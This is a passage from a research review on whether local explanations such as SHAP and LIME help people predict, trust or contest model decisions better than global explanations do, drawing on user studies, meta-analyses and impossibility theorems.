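Participants could see the explanation while predicting, so they could have simply copied the formula's price. Bo and colleagues separately measured how far that price was from the model's prediction. With equal weight on typical and atypical houses, the average gap was about $81,000 for the global formula and $54,000 for the other three. Participants with the other three explanations did only slightly worse than if they had copied the price. Those with the global explanation did much worse than if they had copied it, perhaps because the feedback after each house had taught them not to trust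 the formula.

So people do better with the explanation in view mostly because the screen shows them a number closer to the model's prediction. SHAP is the extreme case, since copying the total of its values would give no error. Outside an experiment, the person would usually see the prediction too and wouldn't need to work it out.

### Predicting before the explanation appears

The first estimate for each house is a better measure of what people had learned, since they had seen explanations and predictions only for earlier houses. The global group again did worst, by about $97,000. Across all houses, people with local explanations did about as well as those with the two-region or incremental ones. Bo and colleagues conclude that the understanding people gained from local explanations did not last once the explanations were gone, but their results support this only for atypical houses.

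For atypical houses, the local group did worse than the two groups whose explanations divided the houses by size. The paper is inconsistent about how much worse. It gives the local group's average error as $292,800, but it gives $104,600 both as the difference between the groups and as the average error of the two better ones. The $104,600 is probably the difference, because the paper also describes the difference as 17.7% of the average house price, which comes to $104,600. The better groups' average error would then be about $188,000. This is also more plausible because atypical houses were harder to predict, and $104,600 would be far below the average error for all houses.

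It is also unclear who was in the comparison group. According to the text, it was people with local explanations, but the label on the average includes the global group too. The ranking of the four explanations is clearer. For atypical houses, the two-region and incremental explanations did best, followed by the local one and then the global one.

A local formula can be very accurate about one case and still teach people almost nothing they can use on another. One of the LIME explanations in the paper helps to show this. It explains the predicted price of a house with 1,500 square feet of living area and a grade of 6. The formula starts from a constant of $396,000, and each extra thousand square feet lowers the price by $18,000 and each extra grade by $7,100. Together the features bring the estimate down to $336,000. That is within 0.1% of the model's prediction, but anyone who applied these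 factors to a large house would be badly wrong.

Participants also tried to guess the price that the explanation would give. The average error was $134,200 for the two-region and incremental groups but $231,600 for the global and local groups. People with local explanations were therefore poor at predicting LIME's estimate for a new house, even though overall they predicted the model's price about as well as the better groups did. They may have learned as much from seeing the model's actual prediction after each house as from the explanations. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because nobody saw the predictions without an explanation.

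On atypical houses, local explanations did better than the global explanation, a single linear formula, but worse than the two-region explanation. The two-region explanation is also global in the usual sense, since its two formulas together cover every house. It includes an important interaction, that a bathroom is worth more in a large house, and people could reuse it from one house to the next. The single formula's poor result therefore doesn't show that global explanations are poor in general. One linear formula is a crude description of a random forest, and a beeswarm plot or a set of dependence plots would have shown much more.

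### What people learn from many SHAP values

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, used SHAP itself and tested people on new cases. Participants imagined lending money through an online platform. A random forest predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features, and participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with their predictions. Cells were red if the feature value raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger SHAP values. Participants could sort the table, load another 16 requests, or invent a request and see its prediction.

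In one study, a researcher supervised 40 people by video call. In the other, 107 people worked alone online. The online group first looked at predictions without explanations. Both groups explored the SHAP values for up to ten minutes, wrote a short account of how the model worked, took an eight-question test, and saw their results. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they also understood individual feature values and interactions.

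Six of the test questions asked participants to place a new request in one of five ranges of predicted risk. The other two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Someone who guessed would average about 1.86 correct answers out of eight. The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. Both still did significantly better than chance, and their wrong answers tended to be closer to the truth than random ones.

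| Self-rated understanding after | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Chromik and colleagues interpret the rise and fall as an illusion of explanatory depth, a term Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced in 2002 for people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex things until they have to explain them. The supervised group fits this description well, since its ratings fell when people had to write down how the model worked. The online group's ratings barely moved until people saw their scores, and a low score on any difficult test might have the same effect. Still, the online group ended up less confident than it was before seeing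 any SHAP values, so the early increase was premature.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud. They looked for unusual cells in the table, and all of them realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. Some built rules from partial information. For example, the rule that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk overlooked the effect of another feature, such as gender. The loan officer who carried over the +5 for irregular income made the same kind of mistake.

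The study doesn't show whether the SHAP values helped, because nobody took the test after seeing only the predictions or after seeing a global explanation. The comparison with a global explanation would be especially useful, since people tried so hard to work one out themselves. They scanned the columns for patterns, and some asked for summaries of similar cases or for examples of how features interact, which coloured dependence plots could have given them.

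Technical experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, in which 22 of them saw SHAP explanations and 24 saw LIME explanations. A neural network classified homes in Boston as low, medium or high price. The researchers replaced the feature names with F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about features such as crime rates.

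Participants first studied explanations of three low-price homes. They then answered questions about how the features affected the prediction for two other homes that the model also classified as low-price. The model classified one with high confidence, but the other was close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Correct answers earned 2 points and wrong ones lost 1. With SHAP, the average score, adjusted for differences between participants, fell from 8.18 for the clear case to 5.55 for the borderline one. With LIME, the score did not change significantly.

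Participants saw no explanation for either test home, so the result shows that they applied what they had learned from three explained homes less well to a borderline case. Jalali and colleagues instead describe it as SHAP being harder to understand near the boundary. The study also tested only one clear and one borderline home, and the borderline one may have been harder for some other reason. Most of the participants whom the researchers asked didn't notice the difficulty. Of those 20, 15 said that the clear case had been harder, and none of the 15 had answered the questions about the borderline case correctly.

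In the next task, participants saw one explained home from each price class and predicted the model's output for two new homes. The SHAP group gave 15 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 9 "don't know", so 34% were right, about the same as guessing among the three classes. The task was deliberately difficult because the model misclassified both homes. Many in the SHAP group worked out the true price class and were therefore wrong about the model's output.

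The researchers then showed more explanations, all for cases close to the decision boundary, including misclassified homes and counterfactual examples. The SHAP group's correct answers rose from 15 to 23 out of 44, and the LIME group's from 20 to 31 out of 48. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the two test homes and the questions were unchanged. But it makes sense that borderline examples would help more than typical ones, because they show where the model's output changes. If people have time for only a few local explanations, the choice of cases may matter as much as the choice of method.

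### Comparisons with no explanation and with a global one

To find out whether explanations help on new cases, researchers need to compare predictions made with and without them. Hase and Bansal did this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for other cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In other tests, students predicted the model's output for an altered version of a case.

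Only LIME clearly helped with tabular data, out of five kinds of explanation that did not include SHAP. It raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, across new and altered cases combined. For new cases alone, across both text and tabular data, the gain was 5.7 points and could easily have been chance. The students' ratings of an explanation also didn't predict how much it helped them with altered cases, which is another reason not to measure understanding by asking people whether they understand.

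Results for text were weaker still. In the 2020 paper *Evaluating Explanations*, participants studied a model that classified film reviews, then predicted its output for 20 new reviews without explanations. They were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME explanations, 69% after explanations based on the model's attention weights, and 75% after random ones. The differences were not statistically significant. The paper suggests that people can't learn enough from a few fixed examples and might do better if they could try their own inputs.

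*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tried this and also compared local explanations with a global one. Its models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task people can barely do. Participants worked through 20 reviews with highlighted words and 10 test reviews without highlights. For each review, they guessed the model's output and then edited the text to make the model less confident, without changing what the review said about the hotel. They could watch the model's confidence change as they typed.

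No explanation clearly improved people's guesses about the model's predictions on the test reviews. For a simple linear model, accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% for people who had seen the model's coefficients; random guessing would give about 50%. Editing reviews to lower the model's confidence was a more sensitive test, perhaps because people need to know only a few words that matter, not how all the words combine. People who had seen the coefficients lowered the linear model's confidence by 8.9 points on the test reviews, compared with 5.9 for those who hadn't.

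The other model was BERT, a neural network for text. Local explanations from LIME and another method, integrated gradients, were no better than no explanation at helping people lower BERT's confidence on the test reviews. A linear surrogate that imitated BERT across all the reviews did help. People saw its coefficients as highlights, together with a list of its most influential words. Although the surrogate only approximated BERT, people could learn a word's coefficient once and reuse it, because it was the same in every review, while a local score can change from one review to the next.

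More recent evidence comes mostly from language models. Poché and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by Hong and Roth on predicting how a model responds to altered inputs. A model's step-by-step written reasoning was a much better guide to these responses than scores for individual features.

None of these experiments tested whether people predict new cases better after seeing individual SHAP values or SHAP's own global plots. The closest comparisons, on large houses and hotel reviews, both favoured explanations that people could reuse. Someone who has to predict a model's output would probably learn more from a few patterns that hold across many cases, including the main interactions, than from spending the same time on individual explanations. If they use individual explanations, they should include some borderline cases. They should also test themselves on new cases, because feeling that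 they understand the model is poor evidence that they do.

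## Deciding whether to follow the model's advice

A loan officer could learn to predict the lending model's output perfectly and still make bad loans. The model predicts a 40% risk for the applicant, with SHAP values of +10 for a missed payment, +5 for an irregular income and −15 for having no large debts. Those values are the same whether or not the applicant goes on to repay. They describe how the model produced its estimate, and the officer still has to decide whether that estimate is reasonable for this person.

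The explanation can help if the officer has information that the model didn't use, such as a large new loan that makes the −15 for debts out of date. A global bar chart would also show that debts affect the model's predictions, but not how much they lowered this applicant's predicted risk. An officer without such information has nothing to check the SHAP values against, and a neat list of reasons may only make the advice more persuasive.

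### More agreement or better judgement

Overreliance means following the model's advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is rejecting advice that is right. Many experiments report only how often people's final decisions were correct, which does not separate these two mistakes.

For a yes/no decision, suppose the model is right with probability $p$. People follow its advice with probability $r_c$ when it is correct and $r_w$ when it is wrong. Their own accuracy is then

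$$p\,r_c+(1-p)(1-r_w).$$

If an explanation makes people more trusting in general, the rates at which they follow correct advice ($r_c$) and wrong advice ($r_w$) rise by the same amount $\Delta$, and their accuracy changes by $(2p-1)\Delta$, where $p$ is the share of advice that is correct. With a model that is right 80% of the time, a ten-point rise in both rates makes people six points more accurate, although they are no better at spotting errors and follow more of the wrong advice. If researchers choose cases so that half of the advice is wrong, the same rise leaves accuracy unchanged. To show that an explanation improves people's judgement, a study has to find a wider gap between $r_c$ and $r_w$.

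*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that people could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but that an explanation didn't significantly change this ability.

### Local and global explanations compared directly

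Few studies compare local and global explanations on decisions of this kind. Cau and Spano (2025) did so in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, which reanalyses data from two of their earlier online experiments. In one, 146 people decided whether to approve loans, and in the other, 96 screened job applicants. Everyone saw the model's prediction, its confidence and one kind of explanation. Some saw local explanations, presented as SHAP values or similar scores. The others saw what Cau and Spano call model-centric explanations, which were supposed to describe the model more generally.

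When the model was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with a local explanation as with a model-centric one (p = .030). High model confidence made a bigger difference, multiplying the odds by 2.83. The regression coefficients imply the following rates of correct decisions:

| Explanation | Low model confidence | High model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric | 49% | 73% |
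| Local | 59% | 81% |

The model was right in all these cases, so deciding correctly meant following its advice. The local explanations may have improved people's judgement or only made them more likely to agree with the model. Cases where the model was wrong could show which, but of these, Cau and Spano analysed only the ones where it also had low confidence. They give no results for confident errors, which are probably the hardest for people to resist.

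For the 133 decisions where the model's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, the effect of local explanations depended on need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Local explanations reduced overreliance among people who scored low on this trait and increased it among those who scored high. The difference was significant (p = .041). Cau and Spano suggest that the richer detail may have led the more analytical participants to find justifications for a wrong prediction.

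However, the rates of overreliance in the text of the paper are very different from those implied by its regression table.

| Need for cognition | Explanation | Rate in the text | Rate implied by the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Local | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Local | 24% | 80% |

The effects have the same direction in both columns, but the levels differ widely. The table labels its baseline "hiring", so the regression may have included a task-type term that the table leaves out. Lowering all four log-odds by about 2.4 would bring the implied rates close to those in the text. It remains unclear whether people copied about a fifth of the wrong answers or nearly three-quarters.

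The number of decisions is also puzzling, because each loan participant should have seen two wrong predictions with low confidence, which would make 292 decisions from the loan experiment alone. The table's title mentions "tails", so Cau and Spano may have kept only the people with the lowest and highest scores. They propose adapting explanations to users' personalities, but one interaction at p = .041 in such a small sample is weak support.

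A more basic problem with the comparison is that the loan experiment's model-centric explanation is normally considered local, because it explains one prediction. It was a rule from a method called Anchors, which looks for a short condition under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction as it did for the case in question. For the applicant in the lending example, the rule would be "missed payment and no large debts". Only the hiring experiment, with 96 people, compared a local explanation with a clearly global one, and the paper doesn't report its results separately. Neither analysis included people who saw no explanation, so even a clear advantage for local explanations would not show that they were better than giving none.

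Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, made a cleaner comparison by randomly assigning people to see one of four kinds of explanation or none. Feature importance gave a global ranking of the features, which was the same for every case. Feature contribution showed how much each feature affected the prediction for the current case. The other two kinds showed similar past cases or counterfactual examples (changes to the case that would alter the prediction).

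Of the participants, 782 predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other 561 predicted whether the main tree species in an area of forest was spruce or fir. Wang and Yin chose these two tasks because people know more about one than the other. In a pilot study, 83% said they had more prior knowledge about reoffending. Each participant judged 32 cases, first alone and then again after seeing the model's prediction and any explanation.

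*Are Explanations Helpful?* sets three criteria for a good explanation. It should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when the model is uncertain, and help them trust it when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. In the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the three. In the reoffending task, feature contribution met more of them than the other explanations, including the global ranking.

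This experiment is probably the best evidence that a local explanation can be more useful than a global one to someone judging a model's advice. It also fits the example of the loan officer, because people need some knowledge to notice that a model has given a feature too much weight. But the two tasks differ in many ways besides how much people know about them, and members of the public who feel they know something about crime are not experts on reoffending. The global explanation was also a ranking of features, which is the least informative kind, so the experiment doesn't show how feature contributions would compare with effect plots or a good list of rules.

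### SHAP compared with no explanation

More studies have compared SHAP with no explanation. They test whether local explanations help at all, not whether they are better than global ones.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, studied alerts, which are positive predictions that a person has to check. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates on a machine-learning course judged whether ten positive predictions from a random forest were correct. The model used five features to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students judged each case with only the model's confidence score, then again with SHAP values as well.

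Accuracy was 59% without SHAP values and 61% with them. Because a study can be too small to detect a real effect, Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which indicated that any true difference was less than five percentage points. In a separate set of cases, SHAP values made no meaningful difference to how much mental effort the students reported.

The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, and a model that predicted from 13 features whether pupils would pass mathematics. Each participant saw some cases with SHAP values and others without. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but this result was much less precise. The data were compatible with anything from SHAP values halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

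The explanations did influence what people thought about. When assessing one pupil, 11 of 29 participants with SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of 20 without them. In the first experiment, students wrote that they took an explanation as evidence for the prediction when it matched their intuition, and adjusted the confidence score when it didn't. One group thought a probability was too low because the model had treated a capital gain as evidence against a high income.

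Explanations are supposed to help people catch mistakes this way, yet accuracy barely changed. This may be because an odd-looking explanation is a poor sign of an error. A model can use a real pattern that people find strange, and an explanation can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong. Adjusting predictions because their explanations look odd then removes some errors and adds others.

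Most of the participants were students, and they had little at stake. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports a study with three professional fraud analysts who review purchases for a large online shop. The shop's model automatically approves purchases it scores as low risk and declines those it scores as high risk. The analysts see mainly the purchases in between, where the model's advice is least clear. They can approve a purchase, decline it, or pass it to a senior colleague.

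The researchers measured how much revenue the shop lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what it could have earned. They valued a legitimate sale at four times its price, because the customer may return. Blocking such a sale cost 0.8 times its price on average, since some customers pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent purchase cost three times its price.

The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues included two sham explanations alongside SHAP and two similar methods. One highlighted random features, and the other irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address.

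| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and model score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Details, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% |

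The model's score made the analysts much faster. Adding SHAP values slowed them by 16 seconds per purchase without significantly improving any measure of their decisions. The share of fraud caught was lower with SHAP, but the difference wasn't significant, and only about 75 purchases in each condition were fraudulent. The share of decisions the analysts said they were sure of was more than ten percentage points higher with genuine explanations than with the score alone. Sham explanations didn't have this effect, so the analysts were responding to what the explanations contained.

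Accuracy would have been a misleading measure. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average price, approving everything would have lost the shop about 13% of its possible revenue.

Only three analysts took part, although they were everyone who did this job. They all saw the conditions in the same order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the sham ones last, so some of the extra time with SHAP may have come from getting used to a new display.

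Jesus and colleagues had reported in 2021 that explanations raised accuracy in an experiment with the same three analysts and the same shop. But half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, and analysts couldn't pass a case to a colleague. The later study changed both of these conditions and used more purchases. It found no gain in accuracy either, so the new measure of lost revenue can't be the only reason the results differ. In a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better when they saw a model's predictions with SHAP explanations than when they saw neither. Nobody saw the predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone may have caused the improvement.

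In the largest of these comparisons, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, across five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Reviewers saw the model's score, either alone or with a bar chart of SHAP values and a written list of reasons, then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence. The study tested eight variants of SHAP, which can give different explanations of the same prediction because they fill in unknown features differently.

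None of the variants reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 times the odds without an explanation, for marginal filling, to 1.19 times, for a version that fills in each unknown feature separately. Neither result was significant, and both were imprecise. For someone who would be right 75% of the time without an explanation, the second result is compatible with an accuracy of about 71% to 84%. The study therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, or some harm, from an individual variant.

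Three variants clearly raised the odds of higher confidence, by 49% to 58%: conditional filling, a version based on counterfactual cases, and one that replaces unknown features with their averages. Marginal filling, the default in common SHAP software, had no clear effect on confidence. The choice of variant also affected how clear people found the explanations. But the size of the error in the model's score had the biggest influence on people's accuracy, which suggests that they largely went along with the score whatever explanation they saw.

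People who feel surer without being right more often may check their work or consult colleagues less. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Their data don't quite establish that risk, since a confident reviewer could also be rejecting the advice. In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts became more confident but didn't pass significantly fewer cases to senior colleagues. The danger is clearer when confidence rises and decisions get worse. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which people matched conference papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, but they made significantly worse matches.

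### What the meta-analyses add

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), as evidence that explanations don't significantly improve decisions. It covers 370 effect sizes (separate measured results), not 370 studies as Guo and colleagues report. These come from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023.

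Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from different tasks by measuring effects in standard deviations. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Neither figure depended significantly on whether the AI gave an explanation. The researchers suggest that the field should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

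The meta-analysis covers a broad set of experiments, and its results are consistent with those of the individual studies. It is less direct than a randomised comparison, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways. The results also varied so much between experiments that a modest effect of explanations would be hard to detect. The meta-analysis groups all explanations together, so it can't show whether local ones work better than global ones.

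A newer analysis seems to contradict it, but covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes experiments with simple predictive models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They found that people gained more from AI help when the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). A chatbot's explanation is usually a written argument, which may contain facts the user didn't have, whereas SHAP values only divide a prediction among the model's inputs.

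Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because they tested many characteristics separately and can't tell which of them caused the larger gains. The gains may also have come partly from people agreeing with the AI more often. In the decision tasks, the AI alone was considerably more accurate than people alone, so following it more often would tend to improve their results.

### Whether better tasks or expert users would show a benefit

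Defenders of explanations can reply that many experiments used tasks where an explanation had little chance of helping. Guo and colleagues support this with a reanalysis of two earlier studies. In one, people were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, and highlighting the words that mattered to the model helped them. In the other, which used data from Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

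The explanations of the book and beer reviews had almost no human-complementary value, meaning that they contained little useful information that people weren't already using. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the disappointing result. This is a good reason to measure what people can do without help before testing any explanation. But it doesn't show that a well-chosen task would favour SHAP. In the hotel study, random highlights produced most of the same gain, so the gain may have had little to do with the information the explanation gave about the model.

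Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used a similar control in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* and found a somewhat better result for SHAP. The 796 participants saw explanations from two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. They were right 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with random explanations. Most of the benefit came from a version of the data with extra features, where they were right 69.5% of the time with SHAP and 60.2% with random explanations. On the other version, the figures were 52.6% and 49.5%. Dinu and colleagues think that people with random explanations chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they could see, which was the right choice in six of the ten cases. SHAP may therefore help people choose between models even if it doesn't help them judge a single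 piece of advice.

Another possibility is that explanations only help when people can use them to check the answer, as *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues. If a model declines a loan and points to a court judgment against the applicant, the loan officer can look it up. The officer can't check a SHAP value of +10 for missed payments in the same way, because it only describes the model.

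Guo and colleagues disagree that an explanation has to be verifiable in this way. An officer might know from experience that the model is often wrong when its prediction depends mainly on debts, because the debt records are slow to update. A large SHAP value for debts would then be a useful warning, even though it doesn't prove that this prediction is wrong. That seems right in principle, but the officer has to learn when the model tends to fail, which SHAP values alone don't show. In the studies above, people either judged a few dozen cases at most or, like the fraud analysts, got no feedback on their decisions during the experiment.

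This makes the argument about expert users more plausible. Experts are more likely to have the knowledge needed to question a prediction, and the results from Wang and Yin's reoffending task suggest the same. The 2024 meta-analysis also found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that such people are better at judging when to trust themselves. But this advantage comes from expertise, and the meta-analysis had too few studies to show whether explanations add to it. Of the three studies that tested SHAP with professional fraud analysts, only the 2021 study, in which half of the purchases were fraudulent, reported that explanations made decisions more accurate.

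None of those studies included a global explanation, although fraud analysts would be a good group to test one with. They review cases from the same model every day, so they could learn its general behaviour once, whereas they have to spend time reading a local explanation for every purchase. When Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed their three analysts afterwards, the analysts asked for more context around the highlighted features, such as how those features had related to past decisions. Neither SHAP values nor a global ranking of features provides this. A record of how often the model had been right in similar cases would be much more relevant to deciding whether to follow its advice.

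## Asking what would change an outcome, contesting it, or finding faults

A loan officer can overrule the model's advice. The applicant can't, but may want to know what would have changed it. Take the applicant with a missed payment, an irregular income and no large debts, for whom the lending model $f=20+20A+40BC$ predicts a risk of 40. The SHAP values are +10, +5 and −15. If these were the effects of changing each answer, a regular income would lower the risk by 5 points and large debts would raise it by 15. Running the model on the changed cases gives different results:

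| Change | SHAP value of the current answer | New prediction | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | +10 | 20 | −20 |
| Regular income | +5 | 40 | 0 |
| Large debts | −15 | 80 | +40 |

The mismatch arises partly because SHAP compares the applicant with the background data, not with one particular alternative. Half of the background applicants also missed a payment, so the +10 is half of the 20-point difference a missed payment makes.

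SHAP also averages over every order of learning the features, whereas a what-if question holds all the other facts fixed. Those facts are all fixed only in the orders where the feature in question comes last. With $d$ features, these make up $1/d$ of all orders, which is a third for three features and 5% for twenty. In these orders, irregular income correctly gets no credit.

The global plots are also misleading for this applicant. The partial dependence plot for income regularity suggests that a regular income would lower the risk by 20 points. In a SHAP dependence plot coloured by debts, the drop for people without large debts is 10 points, from +5 to −5. But the applicant's prediction would stay at 40, because the SHAP value for debts would rise from −15 to −5 and cancel that drop. A second local explanation, for the same applicant with a regular income, would show this, but computing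 it requires running the model on the changed case, which already answers the question.

### Opposite models with the same SHAP value

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is much more general than this example. Their main theorem covers every explanation method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP with marginal filling has both properties.

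The theorem concerns a user who sees a feature's score for one case and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in that feature. For example, the output might rise or fall as the feature increases. There are two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the background data lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
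- The type of model is flexible enough to combine either behaviour near the case with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

To see the idea of the proof, suppose a model uses only income, and incomes in the background data are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000. The table gives the predicted risk at five incomes for two possible models. Each model's predicted risk follows a straight line between neighboring incomes in the table.

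| Income | 0 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 15 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Falling model | 15 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 15 |

Both models predict 40 for an applicant who earns 50,000, and both have an average prediction of 30, so income has a SHAP value of +10 in each. Yet a small pay rise would increase this applicant's predicted risk in the rising model and reduce it in the falling one. Any behaviour near the applicant can be combined with any SHAP value, because changing a model's predictions for very different incomes changes its average without affecting its behaviour near the applicant.

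Whatever rule the user follows for interpreting a score of +10, it can't be right about both models. To state this exactly, let specificity be the lowest probability, across all models of the first kind, that the rule gives the right answer. Sensitivity is the same for models of the second kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5, and someone who always answers "rising" gets 1 + 0. In this sense, SHAP is no better than random guessing in the worst case. This doesn't mean that people who read SHAP values this way are wrong half the time about a typical model.

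The theorem applies to two common uses of explanations. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better outcome. The other is checking for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, which shouldn't influence the prediction. Without further assumptions, a SHAP value isn't guaranteed to show correctly whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether small changes to it matter at all.

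They also asked how often such mistakes happen outside the worst case. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they prove that the sign of the SHAP value can disagree with the slope at $x=1$ for between 25% and 50% of the curves, depending on the background data.

Their experiments used ten neural networks for each of eight standard datasets, five of them tabular. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. In almost every test, SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting both the direction of the response and whether it was large. LIME and the model's gradient (its slope at the case) did much better on some, but not all, of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing.

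The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where SHAP does show the direction of a feature's effect. As stated, it also excludes tree models because their output changes in steps, but similar examples are easy to build for them. A user may also know something beyond the score, such as that the lender trained its model so that risk never rises with income, and can then rule out the model in which it does.

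A local explanation shows the user a score for only one case, and this is the limit that matters most when choosing between local and global explanations. A dependence plot of income would show the whole curve, so anyone could tell the rising model from the falling one. In an additive model, such plots answer every what-if question about a single feature, which one local explanation can't do. In a model with interactions, the plots can also mislead, as they did for irregular income.

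### Running the model on the changed case

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model on changed versions of the case. They prove how well this works for detecting whether a feature matters. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen changes, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with probability

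$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

If $L=1$, five runs are enough to detect a 1% effect within a 5% change about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, a detection rate above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a lender but not for an applicant, who has no access to the model.

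Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turn this approach into an explanation for rejected applicants. US law requires lenders to give them the principal reasons for a rejection, and the consumer finance regulator recommends listing no more than four. Many lenders choose the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues instead score each feature by the probability that a random feasible change to it would reverse the decision:

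$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\big(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\mid a\in A_j(x)\big)$$

The set $A_j(x)$ contains the possible changes to feature $j$, along with their unavoidable side effects. For example, nobody can become younger, and a longer account history also means a higher age. In one illustration, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores ⅔. The guarantor feature scores 1 because adding a guarantor always leads to approval, and age scores 0.

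If the lender in the running example approves anyone with a risk below 30, the missed payment is the only feature that scores above zero. SHAP would also list irregular income as a reason for the rejection, although fixing it would not change the decision.

Cheon and colleagues tested how often this happens with three public lending datasets. The table gives the results as shares of all rejected applicants for two kinds of model, logistic regression and XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many decision trees).

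| Data and model | Changing one feature could reverse the decision | SHAP's top four include such a feature | The same, after removing features nobody can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 25.3% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
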